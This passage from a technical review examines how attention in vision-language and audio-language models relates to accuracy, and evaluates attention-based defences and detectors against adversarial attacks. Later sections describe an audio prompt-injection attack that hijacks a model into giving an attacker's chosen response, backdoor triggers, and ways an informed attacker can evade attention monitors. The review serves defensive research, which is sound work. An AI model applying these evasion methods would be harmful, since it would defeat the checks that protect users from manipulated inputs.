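Experimenters can also hide part of the image, which prevents its information from reaching any head. Zhu, Cheng and Zhao did this in *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) on V* Bench, which asks about fine details in photographs. They masked either the regions their model's attention map marked as most important or the same number of random regions.

| Masked regions | Accuracy | Drop |
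|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | – |
| Random | 77.7% | 6.1 points |
| Highest attention | 36.5% | 47.3 points |

An accuracy of 36.5% is roughly what guessing would give on this test, so the masks must have covered nearly all the useful evidence. But the map comes from a separate component, not from the language model's ordinary attention. Zhu and colleagues trained this component to find visual evidence, partly by rewarding it for matching the attention map of another image model.

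The result also doesn't prove that the map shows how this model reached its answers. If a question asks for the colour of a small umbrella, any model will fail when the umbrella is hidden, and a good object detector could have drawn the same mask. Comparing the map with a mask drawn around the object would show whether the map adds anything beyond the object's location.

Tests of ordinary attention maps have found smaller effects. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points on LLaVA and 11.3 on PaliGemma.

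*AnswerMap* (2026) compares attention maps with maps made in other ways. Its own method cuts the picture into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips and gives the model one strip at a time, with the question of whether it contains the target. The score for the cell where two strips cross is the product of their "yes" probabilities.

The researchers then greyed out the eight highest-scoring of the 64 cells and repeated the question. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B changed a correct answer.

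| How the deleted cells were chosen | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap* | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion (greying out one cell at a time) | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-based relevance | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| At random | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On TextVQA, deleting the cells that receive the most attention changes the answers more than deleting random cells, but far less than deleting the cells chosen by the other methods. On GQA, it does no better than deleting random cells. This is partly because much of the attention goes to sinks. The choice of layer may also contribute, since the researchers chose the layer that best located described objects, rather than the one whose cells changed the answers most when deleted. On GQA, the last layer did slightly better, at 4.2%. A map from a few well-chosen heads might do better still.

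Grey squares are unusual in photographs, so the answer might change because of the squares rather than the missing content. Blurring the cells instead changed 54.0% of the TextVQA answers for *AnswerMap* and 19.3% for attention, almost the same as with grey squares. The random deletions are a better control, because they add as many odd patches but rarely change the answer.

Deletion can miss redundant evidence. If a shop's name appears on both its window and its awning, hiding either one alone changes nothing, although the model may have read both. Such redundancy may be common. *AnswerMap* cites a 2026 study by Song, Wang and colleagues, who found that the faithfulness of visual attention varies from input to input, and that often none of the attended regions is necessary by itself. Testing each region alone, as *AnswerMap* does with its strips, can detect redundant evidence because a region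 can be sufficient for the answer without being necessary.

Wrong answers can also depend on particular image regions. When Qwen3-VL-4B wrongly said that an object was present, deleting the cells that *AnswerMap* marked for that object changed 69.5% of the answers, compared with 11.2% for random cells. When the object was present, the figures were 41.0% and 1.4%. Both kinds of deletion changed the false answers more often, probably because those answers had narrower margins. The model seems to have mistaken something in the marked region for the object, so a map can be faithful to a wrong answer.

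Training also affects how faithful attention is. *NAS-PO* (2026) trains vision-language models by reinforcement learning with additional terms that guide their attention to the image. The researchers removed the 15% of patches with the most attention, then the 15% with the least, and compared how often the answer changed. The difference was 0.31 for their model and 0.13 for one trained with the standard method. A finding about attention in one model may therefore not hold for another with the same architecture.

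### Removing a whole input

The simplest experiment removes the sound, the picture or both, and keeps the question. If the prompt still says "look at the picture", a model may respond to the missing picture instead of answering as best it can. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) therefore deletes the input from the user's message and any mention of it from the task description. It also makes the model always choose its most probable next token, so that random sampling can't cause differences between conditions.

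Liu and colleagues blocked all attention to the image, which is close to removing it. LLaVA-1.5 still answered 29.9% of the GQA questions correctly, compared with about 62% when it could use the image. Presumably the model can guess many answers, such as the usual colour of a common object. An attack that made the image completely useless would therefore lower accuracy by only about 32 points.

Low attention to an image isn't necessarily a fault. *Taming Visual Neglect* (2026) studied prompts that contain worked examples with images, and found that forcing the model to attend to the images lowered performance when they added little information beyond the text. In such a task, an attacker would gain nothing by lowering attention to the images further.

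To judge an attack on the audio input, we need to know how accurate the model is without audio. Suppose an attack lowers accuracy from 95% to 91% on two different tests.

| | Clean | Sound removed | Sound attacked | Share of the possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 95% | 90% | 91% | 4 of 5 points (80%) |
| Test B | 95% | 50% | 91% | 4 of 45 points (9%) |

An attack can lower accuracy by the same amount whether it destroys most of the sound's contribution on a test the model can answer almost entirely from the picture, or barely reduces that contribution on a test where the sound is essential. VideoLLaMA 2's accuracy on AVQA reportedly fell by 3.6 points under the attack that lowered attention to the video and by 4.6 points under the one that randomised attention. Either explanation could fit these drops. Measuring the model's accuracy with silence, with a blank video and with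 the question alone would help to show which is right.

An attack can, however, lower accuracy more than removing the sound would. Under the combined attack, VideoLLaMA 2's reported accuracy on AVQA was 3.9%, lower than guessing would give on any ordinary multiple-choice test. A model without the sound could still have used the picture or guessed, so the noise must have disrupted its use of the other inputs or pushed it towards wrong answers.

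### Adding misleading speech

Chen and Ghadiyaram's experiments with added speech show the difference between missing and misleading sound more clearly. The speech names a wrong answer, so one can count how often the model chooses it. On WorldSense, Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy fell from 69.3% to 37.2%, while the share of its answers that matched the speech rose from 9.5% to 43.4%. The two changes, 32 and 34 points, are almost equal, so when the speech made the model wrong, it mostly gave the spoken answer rather than guessing.

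The mix of questions in a test can hide an attack's effect. MMA-Bench has separate questions about what is visible and what is audible. The speech lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy by 0.8 points on the visual questions and 10.7 on the audio questions. A test with equal numbers of both would show a drop of 5.7 points. If nine in ten questions were visual, the drop would be only 1.8 points, although the model would be just as vulnerable on each type.

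On Music-AVQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 12.7 points on questions that need both inputs, compared with 1.4 on visual questions and 1.3 on audio questions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B also lost the most on questions that need both. Removing one input at a time might not predict this pattern, because a model that handles each input well separately may still be misled when it has to combine them.

Older models can lose accuracy without following the speech. PandaGPT, a 2023 model, lost 10.2 points on MMA-Bench's visual questions, but the share of its answers that matched the speech rose by only 0.8 points. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B lost 12.9 points, and its share of matching answers rose by 24.3 points. Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute PandaGPT's low rate of matching answers to its limited ability to recognise speech. PandaGPT apparently processed the voice only as noise, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B understood the words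 and often repeated them as its answer.

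## Whether attention separates right answers from wrong ones

In ordinary use, a vision-language model's attention is about as sharp when it answers wrongly as when it answers correctly. The location of the attention is somewhat more informative, but it does not explain most errors.

Studies seem to disagree on this, largely because they measure three different things. Sharpness is how concentrated the attention is, wherever it falls. Location is how much of it falls on the part of the picture the question is about. Flow is how much attention passes between image patches, and which patches are involved. If a question is about a dog, an attention map with 80% of its weight on the dog is as sharp as one with 80% on a patch of sky, but only the first has the right location. Neither map shows whether the dog's patches exchanged information with other patches earlier in the network.

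### Sharpness

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* tests three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters: LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. For each layer, the researchers averaged the answer tokens' attention to the image over all heads and rescaled it to sum to 1. They then calculated its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_s m_s\log m_s$$

where mₛ is the share of attention on patch s. The entropy is 0 if one patch has all the attention. If LLaVA's 576 patches have equal shares, it is about 6.4. As a second measure, they took the patches that hold the top 30% of the attention, joined neighbouring ones into groups, and counted the groups beyond the first.

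Neither entropy nor the number of extra groups predicted whether an answer was correct. Across 3,090 questions, their correlations with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001, respectively. The 95% confidence intervals rule out a correlation stronger than 0.05 in either direction.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two correlations for the same models and number of questions. All seven people who wrote the first paper also worked on this one, so the two papers count as one body of evidence.

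The pooled questions are an imperfect test of sharpness because a thousand of them ask the model to count objects. Accurate attention to three objects should form three groups, which count as scattered under this measure. In one picture of three baseball players, LLaVA's attention formed three groups, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92.

However, sharpness did no better on POPE alone, where each question asks about a single object. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, was between 0.501 and 0.505 on the three models, compared with 0.5 for random scores.

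Attention sinks may be part of the reason. PaliGemma wrongly answered that a dog on a surfboard wasn't wearing a collar. The entropy of its attention to the image was only 0.321, so a single patch held at least 72% of that attention. Mann and colleagues interpret this as excellent attention to the dog. But a sink in the background would give the same entropy, so we can't tell from the entropy whether the model attended to the dog, let alone to its collar.

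### How attention can matter without predicting accuracy

The masking test on LLaVA and PaliGemma suggests that these same models do depend on the patches they attend to. The researchers report no comparison with masking random patches, so part of the 8- to 11-point loss may come simply from hiding almost a third of the image.

The masking result is compatible with a correlation of zero. The correlation compares different questions with one another, while masking compares the same questions with and without part of the picture. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions about single objects and about whole scenes:

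| Questions | Attention | Accuracy | Accuracy after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one object | sharp | 80% | 60% |
| About the whole scene | scattered | 80% | 78% |

Sharpness says nothing about correctness here, because both groups have the same accuracy. Masking still lowers the overall accuracy by 11 points.

The study's examples fit this explanation. In about 15% of the LLaVA failures examined, attention was concentrated on the relevant object. In one, the model attended only to a chair and answered "No" when asked whether there was a chair. Conversely, attention was scattered in about 22% of the correct cases, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day.

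These percentages are rough evidence at best. The 15% means little unless we know how often equally good attention led to a right answer. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* also attributes the cases to POPE, which asks only whether objects are present, so the question about rain must have come from another source.

The chair example does show that finding the evidence is only one step, since attention can bring in the right information and later processing can still turn it into the wrong word. The researchers tracked the right answer's margin through the layers. At the depth where right and wrong answers differed most, feed-forward networks supplied between 48% and 82% of the margin's growth, depending on the model.

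### Reading correctness from hidden states

The model's hidden states might reveal errors even if attention sharpness doesn't. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that use the hidden state at one layer to predict whether the model's answer is right. The table compares the probes' AUROC with that of the model's confidence in its answer.

| Model | POPE: probe | POPE: confidence | VQAv2: probe | VQAv2: confidence | TextVQA: probe | TextVQA: confidence |
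|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.956 | 0.541 | 0.745 | 0.559 | 0.721 | 0.563 |
| PaliGemma | 0.738 | 0.554 | 0.795 | 0.892 | 0.806 | 0.859 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.971 | 0.532 | 0.778 | 0.892 | 0.852 | 0.774 |

On POPE, the probes separate right answers from wrong ones far better than sharpness or confidence does. On the other two datasets, confidence beats the probe in three of six comparisons. Sampling ten answers and checking how often they agree gave an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81 on POPE, but took ten times the computation.

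Some of the probe results need checking. One table gives 0.956 for the best layer of LLaVA but 0.620 for a linear probe on the last layer, although the paper recommends starting with the last layer. For PaliGemma on LLaVA-Bench, a set of 90 open-ended questions, the first paper gives 0.834 and the second gives 0.738. The second paper also has identical figures for POPE and LLaVA-Bench on all three models, which is very unlikely for such different tests and may be a copying error.

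Complete attention maps carried some information about whether an answer was correct. A network trained on LLaVA's maps from all 32 layers reached 0.725 on POPE. In a separate test on all three models, classifiers trained on 11 summary features, such as entropy and peakiness, were right only 52% to 55% of the time. Unlike the summaries, the complete maps include the location of attention, which may account for much of the difference.

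A hidden state can predict errors without causing them. When the researchers disabled the five neurons that LLaVA's probe relied on most, accuracy fell by 2.0 points, a net loss of four answers out of 200. In PaliGemma, disabling 1,000 random neurons, almost half of one layer, lowered accuracy by one point on a 100-question test.

### Location

Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Mind's Eye*, measured more directly where attention fell. They gave models visual puzzles that require, for example, mentally rotating a shape or folding a piece of paper. The answer options are part of the picture, so the researchers could measure the share of attention on each option while the model wrote out its reasoning. They did this for 200 puzzles, using the final layer and averaging over heads.

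When the model was right, it gave the correct option 24% of its attention and the wrong options an average of 16% each. When it was wrong, it gave 18% to the option it chose and 17% to the correct one. The correlation between attention to the correct option and a correct answer was 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in correctness. Adjusting for background patches that draw attention regardless of content raised the correlation to 0.41.

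The chosen option stands out in the model's attention when the answer is right, but hardly does when it is wrong. A possible explanation is that some puzzles are easier, with a correct option that is both more noticeable and simpler to identify. This seems more likely than the model settling on an option first and then attending to it, because the chosen option should then stand out in wrong answers too.

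The accuracy figures are inconsistent, though. The model answered 87 of the 200 puzzles correctly (43.5%), but the paper reports only 35.7% accuracy for the quarter of puzzles with the most attention to the correct option. With a positive correlation, that quarter should do better than average. The 43.5% is also surprisingly high, since in the main results the best open model averaged 29% over the eight kinds of puzzle and the best closed model averaged 33%. The correlation may therefore come from an unusual sample.

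Sinha and colleagues conclude that attending to the correct option is necessary but not sufficient for a right answer. A correlation of 0.34 supports the claim that it is not sufficient, but not the claim that it is necessary. To show that it is necessary, they would have to remove that attention and see whether the model failed. They did disable individual attention heads in a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, but disabling any one head did not significantly lower performance. Other heads may have compensated, and the model had little accuracy to lose on puzzles where it did little better than guessing.

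### Attending to the evidence and answering wrongly

Attention can fall on the evidence even when the answer is wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used a dataset with hand-drawn boxes around the evidence for each answer. In the deeper layers of several model families, image patches inside the boxes received more attention than those outside, whether the model answered correctly or not. The paper plots attention by layer but doesn't quantify how much it differed between right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show that the location of attention is useless for telling them apart.

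The researchers also tested how well attention locates the evidence. Here the AUROC is the chance that a random patch inside the box gets more attention than a random patch outside it. For LLaVA-1.5 with seven billion parameters, the AUROC averaged 0.84 over all layers and 0.92 over the best four (14, 15, 17 and 19). The researchers picked those four layers using the same 100 examples, so 0.92 is slightly optimistic.

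Mann and colleagues found that LLaVA's attention sharpens abruptly at layer 2 and then stays about equally sharp for 28 layers. They concluded that later attention maps are left over from much earlier perception. But attention can move to a different part of the picture without becoming sharper or more diffuse. If layers 14 to 19 locate the evidence best, attention is probably still changing in a useful way long after its sharpness has levelled off.

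To help the models, Liu and colleagues then darkened the parts of each picture that received little attention and asked the question again. Exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that match the reference word for word, rose by an average of 5.67 points across eight models and four datasets of questions about text in pictures. They take this as a sign that the models had perceived the evidence but failed to use it.

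The evidence for that is less direct than the gain suggests. For four of the eight models, including the one that gained the most, the attention map came from Qwen2.5-VL because extracting their own attention took too much memory, so their gains can't show what those models had perceived. The four models that used attention from their own family still gained 5.5 points on average.

When the researchers darkened the pictures, they also changed the prompt, telling the models to answer only with words from the picture. That change alone could make more answers match the reference exactly, so a fair comparison would use the new prompt with the original picture. They also tested a prompt asking models to focus on the relevant evidence, which barely helped, but that prompt didn't restrict the wording of the answer.

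A model can also attend to the right part of an image and still misperceive it. For example, it can attend to the total on a receipt but misread a digit because the encoder blurred it. The attention map would look correct even though the error occurred during perception.

### Flow between patches

The largest reported gap between right and wrong answers is in how attention flows between image patches. In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) drew a graph for each layer, with a link wherever at least 10% of one image patch's attention went to another. On POPE, links with at least one end in the object the question was about made up 13.1% of all links for right answers and 4.2% for wrong ones, averaged over 100 answers of each kind.

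The threefold difference looks impressive, but object size could produce it. If the links joined patches at random, an object covering a fraction a of the picture would be at one or both ends of

$$1-(1-a)^2$$

of them. An object covering 6.8% of the picture would take part in 13.1% of the links, and one covering 2.1% would take part in 4.2%. Small objects are harder to recognise, so wrong answers may simply involve smaller objects. Xi and colleagues report no correction for size.

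Another problem is that POPE also includes questions about objects that aren't in the picture, which have no patches to link. The paper doesn't explain how it handled these questions. If it counted their share as zero, the averages would depend partly on how many of the right and wrong answers concerned absent objects. A comparison limited to objects in the picture, with right and wrong answers matched for object size, would be much more convincing.

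### Replacing attention with noise

Xi and colleagues also altered the model's attention, which reveals more about its role than the counts do. In selected heads and layers, they replaced the attention scores with values that don't depend on the question: random noise, the image encoder's own attention, or a simple map of how much colour and detail each patch contained.

The table shows the results with noise on VMC-Bench, a multiple-choice test drawn from 20 other datasets. The affected layers were 1 to 27 in Qwen2.5-VL, 18 to 23 in LLaVA-1.5 and 21 to 27 in LLaVA-OneVision.

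| Model | Unaltered | Noise in selected heads | Noise in all heads of those layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.3% | 74.8% | 71.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.7% | 50.7% | 47.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 66.8% | 67.8% | 30.1% |

Noise in the selected heads did not lower accuracy and even seemed to raise it slightly. But the researchers chose the heads and layers by comparing settings on this same benchmark, so gains of one or two points may be due to that choice. The last column shows that the selection matters a lot, since replacing every head in the same seven layers of LLaVA-OneVision cut accuracy by more than half.

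The effect of noise also depends on which layers receive it. Noise in layers 2 to 7 of LLaVA-1.5 lowered accuracy to 36.3%, while noise in layers 18 to 23 did not reduce accuracy. This agrees with the blocking experiments on the same model.

The noise probably left some of Qwen2.5-VL's attention weights intact, perhaps those between words. If it had replaced all attention in 27 of the model's 28 layers, the model could hardly have connected the words of the question, and its result would be hard to believe. Training also makes a difference. Two reasoning models with the same architecture, Orsta-7B and Ocean-R1, scored below 9% when noise replaced all heads in the same layers. That is worse than guessing, so the noise must have disrupted their ability to produce a usable answer.

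This experiment comes closer to changing attention alone than an attack on the input does, because the picture, the question and the value vectors in the first affected layer all stay the same. Some heads can lose their learned attention pattern without any loss of accuracy, as one would expect if other heads supply the same information, but this doesn't show that the model can do without attention as a whole.

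### What correlation can't show

A strong correlation between well-placed attention and right answers wouldn't prove that moving attention changes the answer. A large, clear object may draw attention and also be easy to recognise. If so, forcing a model to attend to a small, blurred object would improve the attention map but not the answer. To separate these explanations, researchers need to change the attention while keeping the question and picture fixed, as Kadir and Sonntag did when they steered attention heads towards or away from the correct photo.

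A weak correlation between where a model attends and whether it answers correctly doesn't prove that the model is safe from attacks on its attention. For example, a model might attend to the right object in 99% of pictures and make its errors by misinterpreting that object. Where it attends would then barely predict its errors, because that hardly varies. An attacker could still ruin the model's accuracy by moving its attention in every picture to the background, where it almost never falls in normal use.

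All of these measurements come from models that answer questions about still images. A model that also processes audio can make a mistake by attending to the wrong moment or the wrong input, and an attention map of an image would not show either mistake.

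## Using attention to detect or resist attacks

If keeping a model's attention stable makes the model harder to fool, attention was probably part of how the attack worked. Several defences that stabilise attention lower attack success, but the gains are mostly small or shrink when the attacker takes the defence into account. Detectors that flag unusual attention work well on familiar attacks, but in a test on audio, an attacker who knew about the detector evaded it 31% of the time, compared with 7% for one who didn't.

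### Subtracting the attention of function words

Tian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, suspected that function words such as "the", "of" and "is" make models easier to attack. These words mean little on their own, so an attacker may find it easier to match an altered image to them than to "dog" or "violin". Their defence, Function-word De-Attention (FDA), is for models with a fusion encoder, in which the words of a caption attend to the patches of an image.

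FDA computes a head's normal output O, then masks everything in the caption except the function words and computes a second set of attention logits from those. It applies a softmax to these logits twice, once across the image patches and once across the words, and multiplies each result by the value vectors. The two resulting outputs represent what the function words alone draw from the image. FDA subtracts each from the normal output and keeps the smaller result for every element:

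$$\hat{O}=\min\big(O-G(O_{\text{patches}}),\;O-G(O_{\text{words}})\big)$$

G controls the strength of the subtraction. Tian and colleagues applied the subtraction in half the heads of the first one or two fusion layers and fine-tuned the model as usual. The subtraction changes the head's output directly, so any benefit is only indirect evidence about attention weights.

The tests used three models that match pictures with captions. The attacker alters a picture so that it comes up in a search for an unrelated caption. The table shows results on Flickr30k photos with a perturbation budget of 4/255, first without FDA and then with it. PGD is projected gradient descent, and APGD is a version that adjusts its own step size. The success rate is the average of how often the altered picture ranks first and how often it ranks in the top five.

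| Model | Correct first result, no attack | PGD success | APGD success | APGD success, function words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 95.9% → 95.6% | 8.7% → 7.9% | 16.1% → 13.7% | 80.9% → 75.8% |
| TCL | 94.9% → 94.4% | 37.7% → 30.4% | 81.1% → 58.6% | 81.6% → 86.2% |
| BLIP | 97.2% → 96.5% | 61.2% → 15.9% | 86.4% → 28.4% | 71.3% → 60.6% |

FDA lowers accuracy on clean images by less than one point. It reduces the success of the two ordinary attacks a little on ALBEF and a lot on BLIP. The paper gives average reductions of 18%, 13% and 53% for the three models, but these are relative, so a fall from 0.71% to 0.35% in one ALBEF test counts as a reduction of about half.

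The same problem affects the most impressive figure, a reduction of over 90% in visual grounding, where the model has to locate a described object. In one of these tests, the attack had little effect even on the undefended ALBEF, raising the share of trials in which it chose the attacker's location from 10.4% to 20.4%. FDA removed most of that effect, and the share rose only from 11.5% to 13.3%.

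### An attacker who ignores the function words

All of these attackers could compute gradients through FDA. The attacker in the last column of the table also masked the function words while searching for a perturbation. This was by far the strongest attack on ALBEF even without the defence, so a capable attacker would use it anyway. If the attacker picks the best of the three attacks each time, FDA substantially protects only BLIP, where it lowers the attack success rate from 86.4% to 60.6%. The rate falls from 80.9% to 75.8% on ALBEF and rises from 81.6% to 86.2% on TCL.

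Tian and colleagues may have rejected a better version of their defense, which applies the subtraction in ALBEF's text encoder instead of its fusion encoder. They ranked this version last, and the two ordinary attacks succeeded more often against it. But the masked attack's success rate, averaged over both search directions, fell from 79.0% to 17.3%. The most successful of the three attacks reached 24.7%, compared with 73.1% against the version they chose. Accuracy on clean images was 0.4 points lower.

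It is also unclear how much the choice of words matters. Subtracting the attention of function words reduced the success of the two ordinary attacks on ALBEF by 23% in relative terms, compared with 15% for adjectives, which carry meaning, and 8% for an equal number of words chosen for their low similarity to the image. Function words worked best, but part of the benefit seems to come from subtracting the attention of almost any words.

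Against untargeted attacks, Tian and colleagues tested FDA only together with adversarial training, which fine-tunes a model on attacked images. For image and caption search, adding FDA increased the relative reduction by 0.4 to 4 points over adversarial training alone. They did not test FDA on models like LLaVA or Qwen, which join image and text tokens into one sequence.

### Stabilising CLIP's explanation maps

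Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution*, trained CLIP to keep its explanation maps stable under attack. The encoders stay frozen, and training adjusts only a few added vectors called prompts. For image patch i, the map's value is

$$A_i=\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}$$

where λᵢ is the cosine similarity between the class token's query and the patch's key in the last layer, vᵢ is the patch's value vector, and w_c measures how strongly the match between image and label responds to element c of the attention output. The cosine replaces the softmax weight, which Feng and colleagues consider too concentrated on a few patches. The map therefore combines a form of attention with the content of the patch and its effect on the decision. They make a similar map for the words of the label.

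The training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{clean}}+5L_{\text{attacked}}+0.05L_{\text{image map}}+0.03L_{\text{text map}}$$

The first two terms penalise wrong labels on clean and attacked images. The other two penalise differences between the maps for a clean image and its attacked version. Feng and colleagues added the terms one at a time to measure what each contributes. The table shows average accuracy over 11 datasets, on classes that did not appear in training.

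| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only | 46.2% | 20.3% |
| + clean images | 51.7% | 23.4% |
| + image map | 53.4% | 24.2% |
| + text map | 55.7% | 25.4% |

The two map terms add 2.1 points under attack, less than the 3.1 points gained by including clean images. They also raise clean accuracy by 4.0 points. In relative terms, their gains with and without the attack are similar, at about 8% to 9%. One would expect this if the map terms mainly helped the model learn new classes from a few examples. They may also have made attention harder to move, but accuracy doesn't measure that.

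In another test, Feng and colleagues trained on ImageNet and measured average accuracy across all 11 datasets. Under attack, their method reached 24.7%, compared with 24.2% for the best earlier method and 4.3% for the original CLIP. Nearly all of the improvement over CLIP therefore comes from adversarial training, which earlier methods already used.

The attack in these tests took 100 gradient steps through the trained model. This is a reasonable test against an informed attacker, because the map terms are used only during training and the finished model has no extra defence to evade. But the attack was designed only to change the label, so it is unknown whether the training would stop an attack like X-Shift, which tries to change the attention map while keeping the prediction the same. An earlier defence for CLIP also aligned attention maps from clean and attacked images. In *Text-Guided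 Attention is All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) report that it improved accuracy under attack by 9.58% over previous methods, across 16 datasets.

### Moving attention back

A more direct test is to restore a model's attention on an image that already fools it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this on InstructBLIP in *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*. They added a second perturbation to each attacked image that moved the model's attention towards its attention on the clean original. The loss measured only attention from the first answer token to the image tokens and didn't use the correct answer.

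The table shows the effect on the VQA score, which measures agreement with human answers. All the added perturbations had a limit of 32/255.

| Change to the attacked image | VQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.9 |
| Random noise | 31.3 |
| Towards attention on the clean image | 45.9 |
| Towards attention on a noisy copy of the attacked image | 44.6–46.2 |

The score on clean images was 76.0, so the attention loss recovered about 40% of the drop caused by the attack. Random noise of the same strength recovered much less, which makes this some of the best evidence that attention is connected to the failure.

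The last row complicates that reading. A defender doesn't have the clean image, so Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the attacked image and used the model's attention on that copy as the target. Attention on the noisy copy was only slightly closer to the clean pattern than attention on the attacked image, yet it worked just as well as a target. Perhaps moving attention away from the attacked image's pattern in any direction disrupts a finely tuned perturbation. Using attention on an unrelated image as the target would help test this. The defence's perturbation also changes the values of the image tokens, so the recovery may not come from attention alone.

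A refined version raised the score on attacked images to 54.7 but lowered it on clean ones from 76.0 to 63.3. Zhang and colleagues also tested this version against an attacker who knew about the defence. LLaVA-1.5 scored 60.2 against this attacker and 54.9 against one who didn't, even though knowing about the defence should help an attacker. This is probably because the informed attacker had a smaller perturbation budget, 8/255 instead of 16/255, so the comparison doesn't show how much that knowledge helps.

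### Asking an irrelevant question

A defender can also check attention for signs of tampering without changing it. The model's confidence is often a poor warning, since it can stay high when an attack has made the answer wrong. *PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) instead asks the model an irrelevant question about every image, such as "Is there a clock?", and examines the model's attention while ignoring its answer.

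PIP records how much attention the first answer token gives to each of InstructBLIP's 32 image tokens. For each image token, it keeps the highest value among the attention heads in each of 32 layers, which gives 1,024 numbers per image. A linear classifier then uses these numbers to label the image as clean or altered. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on 5,000 COCO photos and on adversarially altered versions of the same photos.

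On new COCO photos, PIP caught 96.5% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones. It also caught every image from an attack on the image encoder, although it was trained only on attacks that target the model's answer. It was less effective against smaller perturbations. When trained on perturbations of up to 8/255, it caught 83% of images altered by up to 4/255 and 38% of those altered by up to 2/255. These figures count all altered images, whether or not the alteration changed the model's answer.

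The single-question PIP detector seems to raise more false alarms on unfamiliar photos. Its results on ImageNet photos imply that it flags 10% of clean images, while its COCO results imply 1% for every attack except the encoder attack. Zhang and colleagues report 10% for that attack and blame the difference between the attacks. But the attack can't affect how often the detector flags clean images if those images and the classifier are the same. The COCO results for the encoder attack are identical to the ImageNet ones, probably through a copying error. False alarms on unfamiliar photos are a more serious problem for a public service than a difference between attacks. If one image in 1,000 were altered, a 10% rate would produce about 100 false alarms for each real one.

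Requiring alarms on three questions lowered the false alarm rate on ImageNet to 5.7% and the detection rate from 93.8% to 90.3%. Zhang and colleagues did not test PIP against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could add a loss term that keeps attention normal for the clock question, or for many questions if the defender picks one at random.

Attention can also reveal a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants during training and later triggers with a mark in the image. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) found that the training samples carrying the trigger had much lower attention entropy in some layers than clean ones. *EntropyScan* (2026) uses entropy to find models that already contain a backdoor. Entropy is low when a small trigger draws most of the attention, though low entropy hardly predicts ordinary errors.

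### Detecting altered sound

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that take in sound and text. The attack hides a perturbation in a recording to make the model give the attacker's chosen response whatever the user asks. The paper's detector measures, in every layer and head, how much more attention the response gives to the recording than to the user's request. A linear classifier uses these differences to label the recording as clean or attacked.

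The detector caught 93% of the altered recordings, and 98% of its alarms were correct. Asking the model to check its own response caught only 28%. In a further test, the attacker knew about the detector and settled for a smaller shift in attention. The detector then caught 69% of the altered recordings, and 90% of its alarms were correct. The attack's success rate fell by at most 0.10.

The informed attacker lost little by weakening the attention loss because the attack doesn't depend much on it. When the researchers trained the attack on many different requests, removing the loss entirely lowered success by only 0.01 to 0.14. Attention to the recording still rose during training without the loss, so the detector still has a signal to use. But the attacker in this test only weakened the loss. One who added a penalty for attention that the detector would flag as unusual might escape detection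 more often.

*Seeing No Evil* (2026) suggests correcting attention directly when an altered image draws it away from the model's safety instructions. The defence adds a constant b to the attention logits of those instructions, which multiplies their weight relative to other tokens by e^b. If the instructions have 5% of the attention, a constant of 2 raises their share to 28%. The defence could also raise their share on harmless inputs, so a fair evaluation has to include accuracy on those inputs.

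### What an attention monitor could miss

The attacks on VideoLLaMA 2 show why total attention is a poor way to detect attacks. Hussain and colleagues found that the combined attack raised attention to the sound in every layer, so a monitor could probably detect it at any of them. But the answer-likelihood attack barely changed average attention to the sound. The encoder attack and the attack on video attention raised it by similar amounts, so a threshold on this average would barely distinguish a very damaging attack from a fairly weak one. PIP's detailed attention pattern might separate them, but PIP would need retraining for each model.

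Some newer detectors don't use attention weights. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare an image with many general text prompts and look for an unusual pattern of similarities. Their tests include attacks designed with knowledge of the detector. *AVERT* (2026) asks irrelevant questions, as PIP does, but checks whether the model's original answer is still a likely reply. If "I cannot assist" remains a likely reply to "What is 17 plus 25?", the image is probably controlling the answer. *AVERT* can also remove unusual directions from each attention head. Removing four per head brought attack success close to zero, whereas removing 32 random directions left it at 36%. This suggests that the content passing through the heads matters, as well as where they attend.

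Checking a model's answer can't detect an attack that shifts attention without changing the answer. Published detection rates may also exclude such attacks. For example, *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) reports a detector for CLIP that caught 99.97% of attacks, with 27 false alarms among 100,000 normal images, but the detection rate counts only successful attacks.

PIP and the sound detector could in principle catch an attack that changes only attention, since they don't depend on whether the answer is right, but neither study tested such an attack. Testing them on X-Shift would not be enough, because it doesn't target a language model's attention. A proper test would alter images to shift the language model's attention while keeping its answer fixed, then compare how often PIP flags those images with how often it flags images with equally strong random noise.
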